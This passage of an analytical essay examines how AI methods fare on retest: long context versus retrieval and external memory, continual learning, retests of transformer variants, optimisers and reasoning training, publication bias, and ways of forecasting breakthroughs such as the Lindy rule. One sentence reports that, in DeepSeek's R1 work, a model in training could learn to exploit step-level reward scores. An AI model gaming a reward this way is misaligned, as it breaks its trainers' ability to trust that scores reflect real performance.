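| Five matching examples for each word | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the book's examples. For translation into English, the examples alone worked as well as the whole book, with less than a fifth of the text. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher, but its lead fell to 0.7 points when the examples were in a tidier format with a note on each word. Aycock and colleagues could predict the scores from the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, which left little for the grammar rules to explain.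 Even when the prompt contained only the book's explanations, the improvement may have come mostly from the Kalamang words in them.

The last row of the table, for plain retrieval, counts most against long context. For each word in the sentence to be translated, a program looked up the five most similar examples. Retrieval used less than 1 percent as much text as the book, yet scored 4.5 points higher translating into Kalamang and one point lower translating into English.

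Adding text to the prompt could even make translation worse. Gemini could already translate into Guarani, a South American language, to some extent, and scored 26.6 without help. With a Guarani grammar in the prompt, its score fell to 22.2.

Gemini did learn something from its prompt, since its score on Kalamang tripled. It also made some use of grammar when the task called for it. Adding a long, standardised description of the language's features, such as its word order, to the book's examples made Gemini up to 3 points more accurate at telling real Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones. These results come from a cheap model of 2024, and a reasoning model might apply the rules much better. But the Kalamang demonstration fell short as evidence that a model could learn a language from a description of it, because its success came mostly from vocabulary and examples, which a simple search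 could supply at far lower cost.

### Memory outside the window

An alternative is to keep most of the material outside the window and load only what the model needs. AutoGPT had tried this with its database of past results, but it still lost track of what it had done. MemGPT, which researchers at Berkeley introduced in October 2023, gave the model more control by letting it call functions to save notes, search them and bring them back into the window. It borrowed this idea from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its much larger disk. When the window was nearly full, the program warned the model to save anything important, then replaced the oldest messages with a summary.

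Commercial products later adopted similar designs. In September 2025, Anthropic gave Claude a folder of memory files and a way to clear old search results from its context window. Anthropic reported that the two together improved performance on its own search tasks by 39 percent.

OpenAI's coding program Codex used to summarise a long session whenever the context window filled up. Each summary could drop details, such as why an attempted repair had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes from one window to the next and search the earlier windows for anything the notes left out. OpenAI added this search even though the model had nearly perfect scores on MRCR, a test of retrieving information from long contexts, so a model that could read a million tokens very well still needed external memory.

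Researchers at Meta, MIT and the University of Washington have tried training models to edit their own context instead of relying on fixed rules for summarising and retrieval (InfoQ, *Context Language Models*, 2026). They report substantial gains in performance and efficiency.

Better models also benefit more from keeping notes. Anthropic had Claude Fable 5 play Slay the Spire, a card game that takes many attempts to master, with and without files that lasted between sessions. The files improved its performance three times as much as they improved Opus 4.8's. Anthropic didn't give the underlying scores in its announcement, so the size of either improvement is unknown. As with agent loops, though, a method that helps one model only a little may help its successor much more.

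Outdated memories can make an agent perform worse than having no memory at all. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, one with no memory scored 0.31, and one that retired outdated entries scored 0.95. Bronsdon's newsletter has a sponsor that sells memory software, but the problem is easy to recognise. His own agent told him that an approval was still pending a week after he had dealt with it. Anthropic and OpenAI now run a process called "dreaming", which reviews and rewrites an agent's memories between sessions. A longer context window doesn't solve the problem, because it holds the old fact as well as the new one.

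### Search inside the model

The choice between retrieval and long context has become less clear-cut, since attention is a kind of search. *UNREAL* describes how to search a long text with it. The method splits the text into passages, averages the keys of the tokens in each passage, and averages the queries of the tokens in the question. It then ranks the passages by the dot product of each passage's average key with the question's average query. An ordinary retrieval system ranks passages in the same way, but this method uses vectors that the model has already computed for attention.

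*UNREAL* also compared selected passages with full-context reading on LOFT, a set of tests Google DeepMind built to see whether long context could replace retrieval. Selection gave better answers however many passages the model was allowed. A frontier model might lose less by reading everything, but its users would still have to pay for the extra tokens. On the present evidence, long context has fallen short as a replacement for retrieval, though it has made retrieval easier, because a search that can return 200 passages instead of five is less likely to miss the right one.

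0GM-2.0, released in December 2026, goes further in this direction. According to Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, it can draw on 120 million tokens of built-in memory, picking out relevant parts when it needs them. On MuSiQue, which requires a model to connect two to four separate facts, it scored 4.48 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for a smaller model with an earlier version of the design. 0G Labs reports that 0GM-2.0 beat Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on seven of ten tests. But the company gave those models a standard retrieval system, so the comparison doesn't show how they would do with their own memory tools, or with the text placed directly in their million-token context windows when it fits.

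### Can a long prompt replace continual learning?

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its release. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the lack of it was a major obstacle to useful AI. In his view, people become valuable at work by noticing small failures and improving over months, whereas a model can learn a user's preferences during a session but then loses them. He compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong.

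Amodei's reply, in effect, is that a long enough context window never has to lose anything. The disagreement depends partly on whether a model learns as much from reading a text as from training on it. Aycock and colleagues have a small piece of evidence that reading can work better, at least for about a thousand sentences and a model that has already had a lot of other training. Gemini translated 6 to 12 points worse after they trained it on the Kalamang example sentences than when it had the same sentences in its prompt. A small translation model did better with training. After an hour on a single graphics chip, it scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, though it was 6 points behind translating into English. It also kept what it had learned, while Gemini needed the book again for the next session.

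Cost is a problem for the largest windows. A hundred million words is about 133 million tokens, and the keys and values for that many tokens would take up 17 terabytes even for a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B. At Fable 5.2's price for cached text, reading them would cost about $27 per question. A system could avoid most of this by selecting what to read, as 0GM-2.0 does, but then it might miss a lesson from months ago that turned out to matter.

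Some skills are also hard to put into words, as in Patel's saxophone example. A complete record of past work would contain more than notes do, and a model might learn from it as Gemini learned from example sentences. But a skill may depend on thousands of small corrections, and results on GraphWalks suggest that models still have some trouble combining facts from across a long input.

Some researchers at Google still want to change a model's weights. In Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni write that models "remain largely static" after release, despite what they can learn from a prompt. They propose a "sleep" phase in which a model absorbs new facts into its lasting knowledge. The main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old abilities. This is one reason developers don't retrain a model every night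 on the day's work. Continual learning was also on Hassabis's list of possible missing breakthroughs.

An employer may not care where the learning is stored, as long as the assistant is better at the job after six months. A fair test would give the same model the same job for that long, once with notes, once with its full history and once with regular retraining, at similar cost. The Slay the Spire result shows that notes can help, but a game gives much clearer feedback than most jobs. The deadline for Aschenbrenner's hope of onboarding a model this way is the end of 2027.

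## What retests show about announced methods, and which failures go unrecorded

Agent loops, prompt search, retrieval and long context all fell short of at least some expectations. Anyone looking for disappointments can find four, so these examples are no basis for estimating the *hit rate*, the share of heralded methods that deliver what their promoters promised. Estimating it would require a list of methods drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out.

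The closest thing to such a list is a bulk retest, in which researchers try many published methods under the same conditions. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) did this for changes to the transformer's design in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) did the same for newer changes in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) covered optimisers, the rules for how far to shift each weight during training, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran a set of reasoning models for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*.

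| Retest | Methods | Test | What held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 51 variants of the transformer | Predicting unseen text | 15 beat the standard transformer |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 newer variants | Average of 12 benchmarks | 2 clearly beat the baseline, and 1 of those failed to train at a larger size |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 optimisers | Data needed to predict text equally well | 7 beat the usual optimiser, none by more than about 1.4 times |
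| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 8 reasoning models with extra reinforcement learning | Six sets of maths problems | 1 improved robustly |

### Changes to the transformer

Narang and colleagues implemented every variant in the same code and trained each with the same settings. With a few exceptions, each variant was about the same size as a standard transformer with 223 million weights or used about as much computation. The researchers compared the models by loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The standard transformer ended training with a loss of 1.838, and 15 of the 51 variants ended with a lower one.

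Those 15 include fewer than 15 good ideas, because five are versions of the same one, a gated layer in which one set of numbers controls how much of another gets through. The smallest lead, 0.004, is also less than the typical difference between two runs of the standard model early in training.

The researchers also checked their own work for mistakes. They asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and the six who replied all said it was right. They also tried 25 more configurations of one disappointing variant, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, but the standard transformer reached 2.182 after the same amount of training.

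Most of the variants that did help were minor changes, made the model bigger or slower, or were developed in the codebase that Narang and colleagues used. The last group is a little worrying, because if a method works best in the software where its inventors developed it, some of its benefit may come from details that nobody wrote down.

Developers adopted several of the changes that had done well in 2021. The baseline that Zhao and colleagues used in 2026 already had a gated layer and the simpler normalisation step, so newer changes had to improve on a better model. A lower success rate in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that the ideas had got worse.

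At 1.2 billion weights, six of the 19 newer variants scored significantly above the baseline when each was considered on its own. But 19 tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have about a 62 percent chance of producing at least one. Two variants, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed a stricter threshold that allows for this. HybridNorm then broke down in all three attempts to train it at 3 billion weights.

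The strict count probably misses some real improvements. Zhao and colleagues successfully trained seven promising variants at the larger size, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They ran that baseline only once, so an unusually low score could have made all seven look better than they are. At the smaller size, though, scores for the same model varied by only about 0.2 points between runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain gains this large. Between one and seven of the 19 seem to help, depending on the standard of proof, and three of the seven share a component.

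A retest can also be unfair to a method. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version of HyperConnections, a way of passing information between layers, because their shared code did not support the full version. The simplified version did worse than the baseline and broke down at the larger size. These results are only weak evidence about the full version.

### Optimisers that promised to halve the cost of training

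Optimisers are the best of these cases for judging promises, because their inventors claimed specific speedups. Wen and colleagues compare ten optimisers and list claimed speedups for five of them over AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. The claimed speedup is twofold for Muon, Mars, Sophia and Cautious AdamW, and 1.4-fold for Soap.

They tuned the settings of every optimiser separately, including AdamW. For each of the others, they calculated how many times as much training data AdamW would need to reach the same loss, which is a compute-equivalent gain for a model of fixed size. The highest gain was about 1.4, on small models, and the highest at 1.2 billion weights was about 1.1. At that size the faster optimisers no longer improved benchmark scores. AdamW averaged 67.15 percent and Muon 66.98 percent.

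Weak baselines explain much of the difference between these results and the claims. Several of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning just one of those settings, the learning rate, made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million weights. A new optimiser could therefore look up to twice as fast as AdamW even if it was no faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the measured result.

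Two other comparisons also found that the differences between optimisers are modest or depend on the conditions, but they differ on which optimiser is best. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), some of the 11 optimisers were consistently worse than AdamW, and others beat it for some lengths of training. Mars did better than Muon, the reverse of what Wen and colleagues found. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to smaller batches of training data. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (Schlotthauer, Kroos and colleagues, 2025) compared three optimisers and found a different winner on each measure: Sophia had the lowest loss, Lion took the least computing time, and AdamW had the best benchmark scores. Someone who chose the measure after seeing these results could therefore have presented any of the three as the best.

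Of the five claimed speedups, the four twofold ones fell short, and only Soap's more modest one came close. But seven of the ten optimisers beat AdamW, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, trained it with a version of Muon. Even a speedup of 1.1 times would save about $9 million on a $100 million training run. So the same experiments give a success rate of at most 20 percent if a method has to deliver its claimed speedup, or 70 percent if it only has to beat AdamW.

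### Reasoning methods and a thirty-question exam

Many papers on reasoning measure progress with AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One year's set has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each and found that each model's scores had a standard deviation of at least 5 points between runs. Moving a model to different hardware could change its score by up to 8 points.

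They then tested models built from R1-Distill, a family of small models that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Eight of these had further reinforcement learning meant to make them more accurate. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 percent on several tests, but its three versions averaged between 28.9 and 31.3 percent over ten runs on the 2024 AIME, compared with 28.7 percent for the original model. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0 percent on the 2024 exam and 30.3 percent on the 2025 exam, compared with the original's 22.3 percent in 2025. Two other models made modest gains on the 2024 exam that mostly disappeared on the 2025 exam.

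None of this undermines reasoning training in general. Reinforcement learning did help models that had not already learned to reason from R1. For example, it raised Qwen2.5-Math 7B's score on a set of 500 maths problems from 64 to 79 percent. Training on written-out reasoning from larger models often helped even more. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored 30.5 percent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12.3 percent for the model it was based on.

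Reasoning training counts as either one success or one success followed by a series of variants that mostly added little. Histories of AI tend to record successes under broad names, such as "reasoning", and failures under the names of their papers. Someone who counts broad ideas will therefore find a much higher success rate than someone who counts papers, even if they agree on the result of every experiment.

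The retests show that a published gain often shrinks, and sometimes disappears, when somebody else measures it against a well-prepared baseline. But none of these percentages measures how often heralded methods succeed. Most of the 70 transformer variants attracted little attention outside the field, and a small change with a modest claim is quite different from an agent that was supposed to run a company.

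### Gains that overlap

Even gains that hold up individually can add up to less than expected. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2.

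They also measured the combined effect of all the changes, including the earlier switch to the transformer from the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Two methods may partly fix the same weakness, leaving less for the second to improve. A forecaster who multiplies the gains from several papers will therefore overestimate the total, even if every paper is right.

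That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, and Gundlach and colleagues think the missing part depends on scale. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from about 8 times to 29 times as they moved to a more demanding target. They extended this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 and obtained three factors:

- 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers,
- 3.7 for a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data,
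- 2.6 for all the other changes in their reconstruction.

The product is about 3,400. Because gains multiply, the usual way to divide the credit is by logarithms. The first two changes then account for

ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,400) ≈ 88 percent

of the total. The figure of 352 is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million weights, so it could be far off. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still made up most of the total when they varied the difference between the two trends by 25 percent either way. Their reconstruction stops in 2023 and leaves out reasoning and scaffolds.

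If this is roughly right, a few large changes would matter far more than dozens of small ones, which would help justify short lists of breakthroughs. Forgetting the many transformer variants that failed would hardly affect a forecast. The number of failed attempts to replace the transformer altogether would matter much more, but none of the retests counts those.

It also limits what small retests can establish. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look unimpressive on a small model, and researchers might drop it before testing it on a larger one. The optimisers' gains, by contrast, shrank as models grew. Retests on models of a billion weights could therefore underrate some methods and overrate others.

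The choice of baseline also affects how fast progress appears to be. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers.

### A survey without failures

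The compute-equivalent gains that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2023 look much more impressive than the results of these retests. Their main table lists estimates for 14 methods or combinations of methods applied after a model's main training run. Each had an estimated gain of about 5 or more on at least one test, and many exceeded 20.

The survey contains no failures because it draws on papers that introduced successful methods. Davidson and colleagues took the data for each method from a single paper and ran no experiments of their own. They warn that inventors may be tempted to choose measures and datasets that exaggerate a method's benefit. Inventors are also more likely to compare a method with a bigger model when the comparison is flattering, and nobody can calculate the gain without it.

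Davidson and colleagues' main table gives chain-of-thought prompting a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, based on results from Google's PaLM models. When they recalculated the gain with newer models on different datasets, they got much lower estimates. Chain-of-thought is one of the most successful methods of the period, so the gains from others might shrink even more. The table's entry for agents has a similar problem, because they describe AutoGPT in the text but take the figure from LATS, an expensive tree-search scaffold.

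Some small failures go unnoticed because they are part of a larger success. AlphaCode, a programming system from DeepMind, combined six methods that together raised its success rate from 6.7 to 12.2 percent in one setting. A reader who saw only the total gain might credit all six, but Davidson and colleagues show the rate after each addition. Three raised it and three lowered it slightly. The drops may be noise, and the last method added might do better with more attempts per problem.

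Davidson and colleagues' estimates can help forecasters judge how large a gain can be when a method works and the test suits it, but not how often new methods work. Whether the bias does any harm depends on what people use the figures for. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper, cites the survey when it suggests that regulators leave a roughly tenfold safety margin for future improvements to a model. If that margin is too large, regulators are only more cautious than necessary. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also cites the survey, and estimates that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, grew between 100,000-fold and a million-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or closer to ten million-fold with improvements made after training. In that estimate, an inflated gain makes past progress look faster than it was.

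### How a gain of 5 becomes a gain of 10

Published gains can be too large even if every researcher is honest. Suppose a method really does raise scores by 5 points. Many teams test it, each with a standard error of 4 points, and they publish only when they measure a gain above 8. That is two standard errors, a common threshold for a significant result. The average published gain is then

5 + 4 × φ(0.75) / (1 − Φ(0.75)) ≈ 5 + 4 × 0.301 / 0.227 ≈ 10.3.

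Here 0.75 is the distance from the true gain to the threshold, in standard errors. φ is the height of the bell curve at that point, and 1 − Φ is the share of the area under the curve beyond it. About 23 percent of the teams get a publishable result, and those teams report twice the true gain on average. Reporting only the best score from many prompts inflates it in the same way.

If a method is useless, only 2.3 percent of teams would measure a gain above 8 points, but the gains they reported would average 9.5 points. The size of a published gain would hardly help a reader tell a method that adds 5 points from one that adds nothing. If researchers try ten useless methods for every useful one, about half of the published results will come from useless methods. An accurate retest of everything published would then find an average gain of 2.5 points, a quarter of what the papers reported.

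For the same reason, a method that fails a small retest may still work. If another team repeated the small test and again required 8 points, the useful method would fail 77 percent of the time. A test with 16 times as many questions would cut the standard error to 1 point, and a true gain of 5 points would be hard to miss. STILL-3 was one of the models without a significant improvement in Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, but it scored 6 points above the original model on the 2024 AIME and 1.7 points above it on the 2025 exam, so it may well be slightly better.

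A badly tuned baseline accounted for most of the optimisers' inflated gains. More questions would not have helped, and anyone who repeated the experiment with the same baseline would have got the same wrong answer.

### From a trial to a place on the list

A method usually appears in a history of AI only if somebody tries it, publishes it and publicises it, developers adopt it, and people remember it years later. Suppose that one in ten ideas works, so the odds of success are 1 to 9. If researchers are six times as likely to publish an idea that works as one that fails, the odds among published ideas are 6 to 9, and 40 percent of them work. If developers are then six times as likely to adopt a published idea that works, the odds become 36 to 9, and 80 percent of adopted ideas work. If people are also six times as likely to remember an adopted idea that works, the share rises to 96 percent,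 so a list of remembered methods would show almost none of the failures.

The factor of six is invented, and the real filters are surely uneven. Adoption seems to be a fairly good one, since the gated layers that did well in 2021 became standard. Publicity is more doubtful, since AutoGPT was famous months before researchers published its GAIA results. Frank Geels and Wim Smit offer one explanation in *Failed Technology Futures* (2000), which looks back at old predictions about transport and communications. Promoters need attention and money, so they have a reason to promise a lot before anyone has evidence. If they are right, well-publicized methods should fall short of their promises more often than obscure ones, even when they work just as well.

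AutoGPT's failures are easy to study because so many people watched them. The failures that nobody can count are mostly those that never got out of a laboratory. Losing them raises the apparent success rate, and it can also distort comparisons between kinds of methods. Jerker Denrell described this effect among companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). A risky practice produces some spectacular successes and many bankruptcies, so observers who see only the surviving companies may conclude that the practice is a good one, even if it does nothing for the average company. In AI, ambitious methods could look better than less ambitious ones for the same reason.

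Some successes are missing from the record too. Companies have good reason to keep a valuable training method secret, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that some innovations may be little known outside the firms that use them. The public record could make a leading laboratory's success rate look too high or too low. The missing failures probably outnumber the missing successes, but people outside the laboratories can't check this.

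DeepSeek's technical report on R1, released in January 2025, describes failures of the kind that usually go unrecorded, in a short section on unsuccessful attempts. In the first, a separate model scored each step of R1's reasoning, so that training could reward good steps as well as right answers. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge automatically whether one was correct, and the model in training could learn to exploit the scores. The second was a tree search like the one DeepMind used for the board game Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search.

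Scoring individual steps also appears in Davidson and colleagues' survey, with a compute-equivalent gain of about 8. There, the scores were used to choose the best of many finished solutions. DeepSeek also considered the method useful for that purpose, but failed when it used the method to train a model to produce solutions. DeepSeek cautioned that its failures did not prove either approach hopeless. The original report gave no performance scores for the two attempts, so, unlike the optimisers, they can't be compared with a plain alternative.

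## What forgetting failures does to the estimated rate of breakthroughs

Someone who has forgotten past failures will overestimate the chance that a particular new method will work. But they won't necessarily expect the next breakthrough too soon, because an estimate based on the dates of past breakthroughs doesn't use the failures.

### Successes per year and successes per attempt

Suppose people promoted *n* methods as breakthroughs over *T* years, and *k* of them succeeded. The hit rate is *k*/*n*, and the *addition rate*, or number of successes per year, is *k*/*T*. Forgetting a failure lowers *n* but leaves *k* and *T* unchanged, so it raises the hit rate and doesn't change the addition rate.

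Suppose, in an invented example, that promoters heralded 12 methods over nine years and three succeeded. The hit rate is 25 percent, and the addition rate is one success every three years. A forecaster who remembers all three successes but only one of the nine failures will put the hit rate at three out of four, or 75 percent. If four new methods appear that are about as promising as the old ones, this forecaster will expect three to succeed, while someone with complete records will expect one. But both can forecast one success over the next three years, because both remember three successes in nine years.

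The addition rate also equals the number of methods that promoters herald each year multiplied by the hit rate. With complete records, that is 12/9 × 25 percent, or a third of a success per year. With the forgetful forecaster's records, it is 4/9 × 75 percent, which is also a third. The errors cancel when both numbers come from the same incomplete records. They don't cancel when the forecaster applies a remembered hit rate to a full list of current candidates, which is an easy mistake to make because nobody has had time to forget those candidates.

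A hit rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), which describes an automated research system, cites a project in which about 5,000 generated ideas led to only 21 genuine scientific innovations, or 0.4 percent. The system's own developers had a more modest goal, trying about ten ideas for each paper they started from and hoping that one would work. Methods expected to bring large gains have usually got further than a raw idea, so neither figure is much use for estimating how often they succeed.

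### What can still inflate the yearly count

Forgotten failures can't inflate *k*/*T*, but a forecaster can, for example by counting a recent method as a landmark because the excitement about it is still fresh. Breakthroughs can be hard to recognise at the time, so judging them takes some hindsight. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalls dropping out of a doctoral programme in AI in 2016, thinking that deep learning was a fad. People have had only two years to judge reasoning models, compared with nine for the transformer, and by 2036 they may not consider the two equally important.

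Lists can also leave out older successes. Alexander's list has no entry between 1967 and 2010, although the best-known paper on backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks, came out in 1986, and the LSTM followed in 1997. Adding both would raise the long-run rate and make the recent pace look less like an acceleration.

Splitting one advance into several also raises the count. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, count three breakthroughs in 14 years: AlexNet, a network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, then the transformer, then large language models. Alexander counts the transformer and the language model as one landmark, and human feedback and reasoning as two more. Accepting every entry from both lists gives four breakthroughs since 2017 instead of Alexander's three, though nothing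 more happened. Splitting is harmless for predicting when the next small advance will arrive, but it misleads a forecaster who uses the rate of small advances to predict something as big as the transformer.

The estimated rate also depends on the starting date. Alexander's list has six breakthroughs in about 76 years, or one every 13 years, but three in the nine years from 2017, or one every three years. Starting the count in 2017 because the transformer appeared that year guarantees at least one breakthrough, which biases the estimate upward. If the true rate were 0.2 a year, nine-year windows that open with a breakthrough would contain 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 breakthroughs on average, an apparent rate of 0.31 a year. Leaving out the opening breakthrough removes this bias, and Alexander's list then has two in nine years.

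| Count | Breakthroughs per year | 95% interval | Chance of at least one in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 6 in 76 years | 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 21% |
| Alexander, 3 in 9 years | 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.97 | 63% |
| Alexander, 2 in 9 years (without the transformer) | 0.22 | 0.03 to 0.80 | 49% |
| Lu and colleagues, 3 in 14 years | 0.21 | 0.04 to 0.63 | 47% |
| Lu and colleagues, 2 in 14 years (without AlexNet) | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.52 | 35% |

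The count of six also starts with a success, but dropping that success only lowers the rate from 0.079 to 0.066 a year. Starting with a success inflates the rate most over short windows, which are also the ones people choose to describe the current pace.

### Three events in nine years

Even a careful count leaves very few events to work with. Suppose breakthroughs arrive independently of each other, at a constant average rate. The number in nine years then follows a Poisson distribution. If the average number for such a period is *m*, the chance of getting exactly *k* is

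e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The 95 percent interval contains the averages for which three events would not be very surprising. It runs from *m* = 0.62, where the chance of three or more is only 2.5 percent, to *m* = 8.77, where the chance of three or fewer is only 2.5 percent. Dividing both by nine gives a range of 0.07 to 0.97 breakthroughs a year, or from about one every 15 years to about one a year. The chance of at least one breakthrough in the next three years is 19 percent at the low end and 95 percent at the high end, a range wide enough to include most of the competing views about the future of AI.

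The true uncertainty is probably larger, because breakthroughs don't arrive independently. Human feedback and reasoning both needed a capable language model first, so one big advance can lead to several others, even after a quiet period.

Some forecasters count the insights that are still missing. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* describes a model in which AI progresses by accumulating fundamental advances that improve performance without using more resources. The user guesses what share of them researchers have already found. In a simple version with a steady rate, suppose researchers have found *k* insights in *T* years, and these make up a share *s* of all the insights they need. The number left is *k*(1 − *s*)/*s*. At *k*/*T* insights per year, finding them takes

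*T*(1 − *s*)/*s*

years. The number of insights has cancelled out, so it makes no difference if someone splits each one in two. But the forecast now depends on the guess about *s*. Over a period of 76 years, a share of 80 percent leaves 19 years to go and a share of 50 percent leaves another 76. No record of past methods, with or without the failures, can settle which is right.

### The Lindy rule

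In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander avoids counting breakthroughs by using what he calls Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has already lasted a certain time will typically last about as long again. He applies it to the wait for the next breakthrough, so only the date of the last one matters.

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) shows how the rule can follow from not knowing how often something happens. Here, *T* is the number of years since the last advance of the relevant size.

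1. Suppose that such advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate of *λ* per year. The chance of seeing none for *t* years is e^(−*λt*).
2. Before looking at the evidence, treat every rate from zero to some high maximum *K* as equally likely. The chance of seeing none for *t* years, averaged over all these rates, is (1 − e^(−*Kt*))/(*Kt*), which is close to 1/(*Kt*) when *Kt* is large.
3. Now suppose that *T* years have already gone by without an advance. Dividing the chance of seeing none for *T* + *t* years by the chance of seeing none for *T* years gives

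P(wait longer than *t*) = *T*/(*T* + *t*).

This probability falls to one half when *t* = *T*, so the median wait is *T*. There is a 25 percent chance that the wait will be shorter than *T*/3. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so his median was nine years and his 25th percentile was three. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the same formula gives a median of 16 years and a 25th percentile of just over five.

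The longer the wait has lasted, the longer the rule predicts it will continue, even though the rate never changes. Ord compares this to watching a radioactive particle whose half-life is unknown. Each year the particle survives is further evidence that it belongs to a stable type, though the particle doesn't become more stable with time. If the rate were known, the time already spent waiting would not affect the prediction.

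In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a companion essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander justifies the rule in another way. He imagines finding a geyser with a sign saying that it last erupted 100,000 years ago. It probably won't erupt in the next hour, because that would mean he had happened to arrive at the very end of a long gap. The physicist J. Richard Gott made this argument famous. If the present is a random moment in the gap, there is an even chance that it falls in the first half, in which case at least as much time remains as has passed.

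Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows what is wrong with this reasoning. Half of all gaps in progress are in their first half, but this is true of gaps of all ages taken together. Predicting how long a gap of known age will last requires knowing how long gaps of that age usually last, which can't be worked out from random timing. Caves found six dogs more than ten years old and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not live to twice its age. Under Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, and Caves would have won every bet.

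Ord's derivation avoids this objection because its prior assumption about the rate is explicit. Caves also accepts the rule as the best available guess when there is no evidence about how long such things normally take. For AI, though, there is some evidence, including the other dates on Alexander's list. Small changes to the assumptions also change the result substantially.

| Assumption | Median wait | 25% chance within |
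|---|---|---|
| Nothing as big as the transformer since 2017 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Nothing as big as deep learning since 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years |
| Reasoning was as big as the transformer, so the wait began in 2024 | 2 years | 8 months |
| Nothing as big as the transformer since 2017, but the chance per year has grown in proportion to the time since then | 3.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Nothing as big as the transformer since 2017, but low rates were more likely from the start | 27 years | 7 years |

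The third row is quite plausible, since Epoch AI's comparison found that reasoning may have brought a larger gain than the transformer on maths and science tests. The fourth uses another of Ord's results, for rates that rise with time. The last replaces the assumption that all rates are equally likely with a common alternative, in which the weight on each rate is proportional to 1/√*λ*. This triples Alexander's median, although the historical data are the same.

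Suppose instead that human feedback and reasoning both belong in the same class as the transformer, and use the whole nine-year record with the original assumption about rates. With *k* successes in *T* years, the formula becomes

P(wait longer than *t*) = (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^(*k* + 1).

With *k* = 2, the median is 2.3 years. Alexander's version has *k* = 0 because he is asking about something bigger than anything that has happened since 2017. So the Lindy rule also involves counting, and requires deciding which advances are too small to count.

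Such a rule is hard to prove wrong. Gott tested it on 44 plays running in New York in 1993, and Ord reports that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within the predicted 95 percent range. But that range runs from 1/39 of a play's current age to 39 times its current age. For a wait that has lasted nine years, that means anywhere from 12 weeks to 351 years. Ord also shows that if people estimated once a year that they had as many years left as they had already lived, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. The estimates would still be inaccurate, since a child would expect to die far too soon and a pensioner far too late.

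The rule also measures the time since the last advance that people have recognised. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, so if someone published an equally important idea in 2024, the wait that Alexander is trying to estimate may already be over. But his critics have a particular kind of advance in mind. Some of his readers think AGI needs continual learning, and a new method as important as the transformer might not help with that at all. The chance of getting the particular advance that AGI needs within three years must be lower than the chance of getting some advance of that size, perhaps much lower.

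### More researchers and harder ideas

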